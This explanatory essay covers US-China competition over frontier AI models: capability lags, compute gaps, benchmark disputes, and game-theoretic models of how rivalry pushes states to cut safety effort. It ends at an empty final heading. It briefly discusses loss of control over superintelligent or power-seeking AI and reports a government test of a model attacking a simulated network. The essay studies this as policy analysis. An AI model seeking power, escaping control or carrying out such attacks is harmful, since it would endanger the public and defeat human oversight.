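# AI competition between the United States and China, and the spread of frontier models

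## What are the United States and China competing for, and how close are they?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to use them in business, government and war. The contest centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. Analysts disagree about whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal and how much a seven-month lead matters.

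### What a model is, and who can run it

A model of this kind starts as billions of random numbers. Training repeatedly runs text through them, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce that error, until the model can produce fluent text and working code. The finished numbers are the model's weights. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips, which compute an answer to each request. Training and running a model both use compute, a term for computing work and the hardware that does it. Researchers measure the compute used in training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Whoever trains a model pays for that compute, but anyone who later obtains the weights needs only enough chips to run it.

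The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran its tests on its own cloud servers without sending any queries to Z.ai. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same comparison are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights and sell access, so CAISI had to send its questions to an online service.

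Developers keep more control over closed models than over open-weight ones. OpenAI can cut off a customer or change its safeguards overnight. Z.ai can't control a copy on someone else's server, and CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House cyber official, compares using a closed model to going to a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison slightly overstates what open-weight models provide because, as Edelman also points out, many developers publish the weights but not the training data. With the weights alone, people can run the model as much as they like, but they don't have everything they need to recreate it.

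### Who competes, and for what

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their Chinese rivals include the big internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

The United States and China compete first of all for customers, with American companies ahead in revenue and Chinese models ahead in downloads. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Most of the six release the weights of their best models for free, which brings in many users but little money. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. He also noted that Airbnb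 relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service.

Military use is harder to observe from outside. Chan testified that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) draws on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 about building capable models from the outputs of leading ones. Hacking is the ability outsiders can measure best. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, which took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Nobody was defending the network, so the test was some way from a real operation.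 Kimi K3 showed this ability even though Moonshot built it as a general model, not for cyberattacks.

Several of the American companies also have a longer-term goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would go further, far exceeding humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to Edelman in the Brookings podcast, the founding documents of some American labs state that the company exists to develop such systems. In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also talk about AGI, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats them as exceptions.

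### One race, or several

The US government describes its AI competition with China as a single race. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. US intelligence agencies concluded in their 2025 threat assessment, quoted by Just Security, that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

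The argument for treating this as more than ordinary industrial rivalry is that a lead in AI can compound. AI already does part of the work of building AI. If that share grows, the developer with the best model also improves fastest, and a short lead turns into a long one. At the extreme, it becomes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. On this view, factory robots and app downloads matter little. Anthropic, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, claims that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in chip export controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models. Anthropic would profit from both measures, so its argument should be checked with some care.

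Chan, who makes the fullest case on the other side, told the House committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI. He said they see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that should speed up everything else. On the Brookings podcast he called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He cites the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the later "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services. He also cites the latest Five-Year Plan, which prioritises "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, above all in semiconductors. China has made the most progress on that last goal, self-reliance. Nvidia once held 90 percent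 or more of the Chinese market for AI chips, but by 2025 domestic makers had 41 percent of it.

The description of what Beijing funds looks right, but it may not reveal a different goal, because a shortage of resources would lead to the same behaviour. Brookings says Chinese firms concentrate on efficiency, adoption and hardware partly because they cannot get the chips or the capital to match American data centres. A government that wanted superintelligence but could not buy the computing power for it would also have good reason to talk about factories. The Chinese policy documents are therefore decent evidence of Beijing's priorities under present constraints, but weak evidence of what it would do with ten times the chips.

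It is also unclear whether China is winning the race it has supposedly chosen. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares surveys of AI use that contradict one another. One from 2024 found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. McKinsey found nearly equal rates in 2025, at 56 and 57 percent. Later that year, Microsoft found that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 percent in the United States. China's lead is clear only in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024, against 394,000 in the United States. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that American observers keep mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, and most of those ambitions come from official plans.

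Both guests on the Brookings podcast rejected the word "race" as a description, but Edelman added a qualification. He thinks Washington uses the idea of a race largely to justify policies after the fact, while China's political and economic drive really does revolve around one. For what follows, China's actual final goal may matter less than what each government believes about the other, and senior American officials say publicly that they believe they are in a race.

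### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lag is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into one score per model. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. Since 2023, it has ranged from four to 14 months.

The average over three years is much more reliable than any claim about one model. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 7.4-point gap amounts to a little over six months. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a spread equivalent to about five months of progress.

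Other testers have reached similar estimates. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In its tests, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking it matched a model only four months older. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison that put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By these estimates, the lag in 2026 is about the same as it has been since 2023.

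Headlines, by contrast, have described a narrow gap. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index Report found the American advantage in model quality largely gone. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The gap was 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called it the lowest on record. About seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware checked the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company, and found Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, a gap of 28 percent.

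New American releases account for some of the jump, and Artificial Analysis had also changed its method in the weeks before. Mostly, though, a percentage gap depends on which tests go into it. CAISI's own results for GLM-5.2 make the point better than any argument (scores are percentages; Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
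| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Every strong model scores near 100 on the mathematics test, so it no longer shows which is better. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on its problems. GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as the American models on it. China therefore appears to have caught up if the first two rows are averaged, but far behind if the last two are.

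Developers also choose their own tests. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, its developer. But when UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses. The most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. A model's rank can also fall without the model changing. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September because four American companies had released newer models.

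A lag in months is the best of these measures, but it also has flaws. Epoch dates models by public release, but American labs often hold their strongest models back for months, and there is some evidence that Chinese labs rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead, which is a personal estimate. The lag also shows only how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are today. 80,000 Hours infers from it that China will match the best current American model in about six months, but that holds only if China keeps getting whatever has helped it so far.

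### Sixteen times the computing, seven months of lead

The gap in compute is far larger. ChinaTalk relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same ratio, but for the two countries rather than their labs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States has only about five times China's compute. None of these ratios separates the hardware used to train new models from the hardware used to serve customers.

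American companies are also investing more. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, Chan told the House committee, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. As of April, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, however. Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make their compute around 60 percent more expensive than it would otherwise be. Company budgets also exclude public money, such as China's new $138 billion state venture fund, whose targets include embodied AI. And Edelman observed on the Brookings podcast that far fewer American data centres are on the way to completion than companies have announced.

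Energy is the one input where China is plainly ahead. In 2023, according to CSIS, it generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States and 31.7 percent of the world's total. It also adds capacity faster, while American developers can wait years for a grid connection. Qian counters that industry takes almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that power is useless for computing without advanced chips. That seems right for now, although cheap electricity lets Chinese firms run less efficient domestic chips. It would matter much more if China could make those chips in quantity.

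How can a sixteenfold advantage in compute buy only seven months? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal step forward takes a multiple of the compute behind the last one. IFP reckons on past trends that a sixteenfold ratio should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months:

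lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(ratio of compute)

With the AI Futures Project's ratio of five, the formula gives a lag of seven and a half months, close to what Epoch observes. A ratio of sixteen gives a lag about six months longer than that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It estimates that distillation shortens the lag by about 6.5 months, which in the formula equals a fourfold increase in compute. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for that estimate is scarce.

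Other factors may also help Chinese labs stay close. The AI Futures Project points out that chips on both sides are spread over many companies and uses, so no single American lab can devote the whole national advantage to one model. Know-how also spreads, according to Epoch AI, as researchers gossip, change employers or rebuild methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs also followed quickly after OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before it answers. Followers can spend less too, ChinaTalk argues, because data that a frontier lab buys at a premium sells for far less some months later. Chinese engineers have also made models more efficient, for instance by activating only a fraction of the weights for each word,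 but this gives them a limited advantage because American labs can read the same papers.

The size of a training run can be a poor guide to how well the resulting model performs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, took 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much. By IFP's conversion, that difference in compute should correspond to a gap of nearly two years. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored 2.4 points lower, which is equivalent to about two months' progress. Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative, but it would have to be very far off to change the conclusion.

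Chinese labs may be finding it harder to benefit from American technology. Tom's Hardware reported in November that their lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its rules on rented chips and American labs defend themselves better against distillation. Even a nine-month lead is short, which raises two concerns. The first is that rivalry may weaken safety effort, meaning the money, staff, computing and time that developers spend on making a model safe, including any delay they accept for that purpose. A three-month delay for testing would use up at least a third of the lead. The second is proliferation, the spread of a model's weights or abilities to actors its developer did not choose or cannot supervise. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's index, and someone who steals a model's weights or copies its abilities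 need not wait that long.

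## Why might rivalry between states lead each to spend less on safety?

Safety work takes time, and a state that fears coming second may refuse to spend that time even when it understands the risk. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model this problem precisely. In all of these models, close and hostile rivals have a reason to cut their safety effort. The results differ on whether fear of a disaster would stop them, mainly because the models use different assumptions about what each state expects its rival to do.

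### A lead buys safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Safety and capability are measured on the same scale, so a team that is 0.2 behind can catch up by giving up 0.2 of safety.

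A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. Once the leader has picked its safety level s, the second team can do one of two things:

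- It can stay behind. The leader wins and avoids disaster with probability s, so the second team's payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can overtake, by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. It then wins, and its payoff is about s − D.

Overtaking pays when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore afford

s = D/e, up to a maximum of 1

and any more caution than that would cost it the race. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can afford 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. The second team then gets 0.2 whether it stays behind (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so it has no reason to try.

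In this model the second team never overtakes the leader, but the possibility that it could is enough to make the leader cut its precautions, even though the leader is neither reckless nor mistaken about the danger. The 80 percent isn't a forecast, because nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead into a value of D. The formula shows only whether the risk rises or falls as the lead and the hostility change.

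### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know less. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
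| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' can't tell whether it needs to cut safety to win. A slight cut would improve its chance of winning a little, but it would also make its AI more dangerous in all the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams, that added danger is enough to keep both at full safety. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety and strong ones stay careful, so the risk is high only if every team is weak. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader cuts safety when a strong rival is close behind.

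The last two columns don't always rank in this order, because public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters very little and enmity is low. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a 67 percent risk of disaster with public knowledge and 78 percent with private knowledge. Ignorance is safest in every case. The United States and China are probably closest to public knowledge, the right-hand column, because Epoch AI and CAISI publish test scores for both sides, although American labs keep some of their strongest models hidden.

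Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that information about rivals can have opposite effects. States may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close. The formula s = D/e illustrates both effects. At enmity of 1, a known lead of 0.9 gives a 10 percent chance of disaster, while a known lead of 0.1 gives a 90 percent chance. The percentages in the table are averages over all possible leads, so if two states already know the gap between them, that gap is a better guide to their risk than the average.

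Emery-Xu and colleagues also let races differ in how decisive they are, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. In the 2013 model, the smallest lead guarantees victory. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, which makes sense, since a slight cut in safety then greatly improves the odds of winning.

A state that is behind may also be tempted to use a technology before it has learned to make it safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that such a state holds back until it catches up with the leader if the rivalry is moderate or if the state isn't very capable. If the two states are highly adversarial, the one behind may not hold back.

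### When a disaster is worse than defeat

When enmity is 1, the highest value that Armstrong and colleagues consider, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. That assumption is strange if the disaster is human extinction, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. However, the appendix gives the formulas, so anyone can check the results.

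In one game-theoretic model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, winning is worth 1 and, in a winner-takes-all race, losing is worth 0. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, in which case each state suffers a loss of C. There is no such risk if a pausing state wins. When its rival pauses, a state can raise its chance of winning by racing. The chance rises from 50 to 82 percent if the two states are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible.

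Suppose first that C is 0, so that losing control is no worse than losing the race. The formulas give these payoffs, with the American one first in each cell:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.18, 0.69 |
| **US races** | 0.69, 0.18 | 0.43, 0.43 |

The United States does better by racing than by pausing, whether China pauses (0.69 against 0.50) or races (0.43 against 0.18). China faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 0.43, although both would have had 0.50 if they had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

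Now suppose that both governments believe losing control would harm the winner too, and far more than defeat would. With C at 4, the payoffs become:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **US races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

If China pauses, the United States now does better by pausing too, since racing would bring it only 0.20. If China races, the United States still does better by racing (−0.18 against −0.31). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both states pause and one where both race, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each state is now willing to pause, but only if it trusts the other to do the same.

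Between equal states, a joint pause becomes stable once C reaches about 1.6, but pausing becomes the best choice regardless of what the rival does only at about 8.9. Between those values, the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. The more a state fears disaster, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will pause. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 79 percent chance that its rival will too, while at C = 4, a 31 percent chance is enough.

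When one state is ahead, the two states have different thresholds for pausing. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. It would pause once C reached 1.4, whatever its rival did, but the laggard would join the pause only once C reached 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", and it is presumably what an American official who opposes a pause has in mind.

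A cost of 1.6 is not very high, since it means the drop from defeat to catastrophe is only 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. A government that took a 15 percent chance of extinction seriously would probably put the cost well above that. If governments race anyway, they may not believe in the risk, may not trust each other, or may see defeat as hardly better than extinction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn of the last attitude, citing the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red".

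The thresholds depend on generous assumptions. In this model, pausing removes all danger, and when both states pause, each still has an even chance of being the one to build a safe superintelligence later. A pause that only reduced the risk, or that gave up the technology for good, would be worth less. The 15 percent figure is also a judgement based on surveys of researchers, whose median estimate for extinction alone is often around 5 percent. At a 5 percent risk, the threshold for a joint pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

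Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perceived C is rising, citing polls, open letters and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how much speed a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

### Why a bigger disaster might deter nobody

A finance researcher, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. His model begins later, when two states are close to having a dangerous AI and each must decide whether to deploy it first. Let V be the value of the AI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second. A disaster costs each state K. The payoffs are:

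- for the state that deploys first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)K − I
- for the state that waits while its rival deploys: SπV − (1 − π)K

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)K, appears in both lines. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the point at which a state would rather deploy than wait, that term cancels:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the disaster does not affect whether a state prefers to deploy an AI or let its rival deploy one. In a winner-takes-all race (S = 0) with an 80 percent chance of safety, a deployment cost of 8 and a disaster cost of 100, a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so once the AI is worth 10, but would expect to gain from deploying only once the AI is worth 35. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the AI is worth 20, deploying has an expected payoff of −12 and letting the rival deploy has one of −20, so the state deploys. If a disaster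 costs 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −192 and −200. Deploying is still better by 8, and the suicide region extends to an AI worth 260.

The algebra is right, but the result depends on Tan's assumption that if one state waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous AI, so waiting gives no protection. Tan never compares deployment with mutual restraint, the top left cell of the stag hunt. He defends this by arguing that in a race already under way, the rival's acceleration is the default. He contrasts his result with a RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, who look at the choice before a race begins. They find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first, much as Roussel and colleagues do.

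The size of the disaster matters if a state's restraint can make its rival's restraint more likely, but not if the rival will go ahead regardless. The two views lead to different predictions about a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI disaster. Tan expects such a disaster to change little unless it also leads governments to change the payoffs. In the stag hunt, it would raise C for both governments and make a joint pause easier to reach.

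A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose the loss from a disaster is still 100, and a government believes its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Deploying a worthless AI would then carry an expected loss of 28, and waiting would carry one of 30. The government would do better to deploy, if only to act before its rival. Both governments may well think this way, and if they do, a greater fear of disaster speeds up the race.

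Sharing the prize does help in Tan's model. With the same numbers, if the state that came second could count on about 42 percent of the value, neither state would deploy until the AI was worth 60, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states taken together. Tan also proposes making the deploying party post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. That might work for companies, but it is hard to see who would collect from the US or Chinese government.

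*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms, not states, that push a technology forward while the risk of a common disaster grows. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if, and only if, its rivals stop, which looks like the stag hunt again. But if the firms can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will give up first. This qualifies the earlier finding that ignorance is safest. Not knowing how strong a rival is may reduce the temptation to gamble, but it is harder to stop without knowing whether the rival has stopped.

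### How people play a race in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people respond to the danger itself or to what their rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for a race of at least five rounds. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

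The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players made no fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict how they played. The researchers chose the analyses that produced the interesting results afterwards, so those results need to be replicated. After one player made an unsafe move, the odds that the other would make one in the next round were nearly double. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

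Players' responses to their rival's last move fit the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever the other side does. But the experiment can't test Tan's result, because a player who took risks could ruin only themselves. The participants were also individuals playing for small stakes, not governments.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Some critics argue that racing for security leaves a state less secure. *The Manhattan Trap* (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2025) makes this argument, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) presents a version that covers the dangers of losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI.

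Racing is attractive to a state that believes superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage. That belief may be false. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If the belief is false, racing is still hard to justify, because an advantage that the winner can't keep isn't worth much risk.

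The next premise is that the rival holds the same belief. A state that expects its rival to dominate it permanently has a reason to act first, through sabotage or even war. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible flashpoint. But they add that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacking a nuclear-armed country over what looks like a harmless research programme would be an extraordinary step. The danger would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very quickly.

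Racing is also thought to make loss of control more likely. It leaves less time to work out how to control the AI, draws money and people away from that work, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. This is the mechanism in the 2013 model, but no model can show whether it has operated so far, because that depends on what companies and governments have done.

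Finally, loss of control would hurt the winner as much as the loser, though its likelihood is very uncertain. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, in a review quoted by Rendall and colleagues, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Katzke and Futerman add that even if the AI stays under control, a government with a monopoly on superintelligence could use it against its own citizens.

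Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and that restraint on both sides is the only sound strategy. Their premises don't quite support this conclusion, because they show only that racing adds to some risks, which a government must still weigh against the risk of losing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, that means asking whether C is above 1.6. The argument is persuasive to someone who thinks losing control is both fairly likely and much worse than defeat, but doubting either weakens it considerably.

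### If one side stops, the other may win

Most opponents of a pause argue that a rival may keep developing AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has said that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a healthy lead can also help safety, because a country can "cash in" part of it to spend more time making the AI safe.

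The 2013 model supports Aschenbrenner on this point. With enmity of 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 lets the leader take three times as much safety and cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 40 percent. But a lead reduces the risk only if the leader uses it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on China standing by while the United States pulls ahead, and then either accepting an American safety regime or giving way to force without intolerable losses. And working harder to build the lead would probably make the race more hostile, which reduces the safety that a lead of any given size allows.

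The reply is a strong argument against a one-sided pause. Between equal rivals, stopping alone makes sense only if C is above 8.9, and only a very frightened government would set C that high. The reply is a much weaker argument against a joint pause, because the rival would stop too. Defenders of racing often treat the two proposals as one. The real disagreement is over whether either state could verify, through inspection and monitoring, that the other had stopped.

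The reply also assumes that China is trying to win the same race. Rendall and colleagues think this is far from clear, and they fear that American talk of a race could push Beijing into joining one. They cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In a stag hunt, such talk could do harm even if nobody acted on it, because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

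No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so even rival states have a reason to share methods for controlling one. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The analogy is imperfect because a method for making an AI do what its owner wants might also make it more useful as a weapon, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful.

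### How much depends on the assumptions

All the models of rivalry between states treat each state as a single player with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic. An American president faces an election every four years, and the party in power may choose policies that help it win even if they harm the country later. The United States also has at least five companies competing at or near the frontier, and each may fear the others more than it fears anyone in China. If those companies are the real players, the table's rows for five teams apply, and the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 rises from 42 to 67 percent. Two governments that had agreed to slow down would still have to make their own companies comply.

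The models also assume that safety work always slows development. Some of it clearly does, such as holding back a finished AI for another month of tests. But customers won't use an AI for important work if they can't trust it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the ability to check what an AI has done is becoming a company's most important productive asset. Suppose that the first half of the safety scale, from 0 to 0.5, slows nobody down. In the 2013 model, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 1 could then choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 30 percent. None of the other changes to the model considered here has as large an effect when the lead is this small.

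Nobody has measured how much safety is free in this sense, and the same economists give a reason for pessimism. They expect AI to take on work faster than people can check it, so companies will profit from deploying unverified systems while the rest of society carries the risk. Work that makes a model reliable enough to sell may also do little to prevent a rare catastrophe, so governments can't assume that the market will pay for the precautions they care about most.

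Another assumption is that the race has a single finish, after which the loser drops out. So far, followers have kept going and have usually caught up within months. If that continued up to superintelligence, the winner's advantage would be smaller and states would have less reason to gamble. Roussel and colleagues include the winner's advantage as a variable. When it falls from 1 to 0.7, the harm from disaster at which a joint pause becomes stable drops from 1.6 to 0.8, and the harm at which a state would pause alone drops from 8.9 to 5.9. But a loser that keeps going can also cause a disaster, so even a careful winner would need to help its rivals make their systems safe or stop them from finishing.

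## Has the rivalry reduced safety work in practice?

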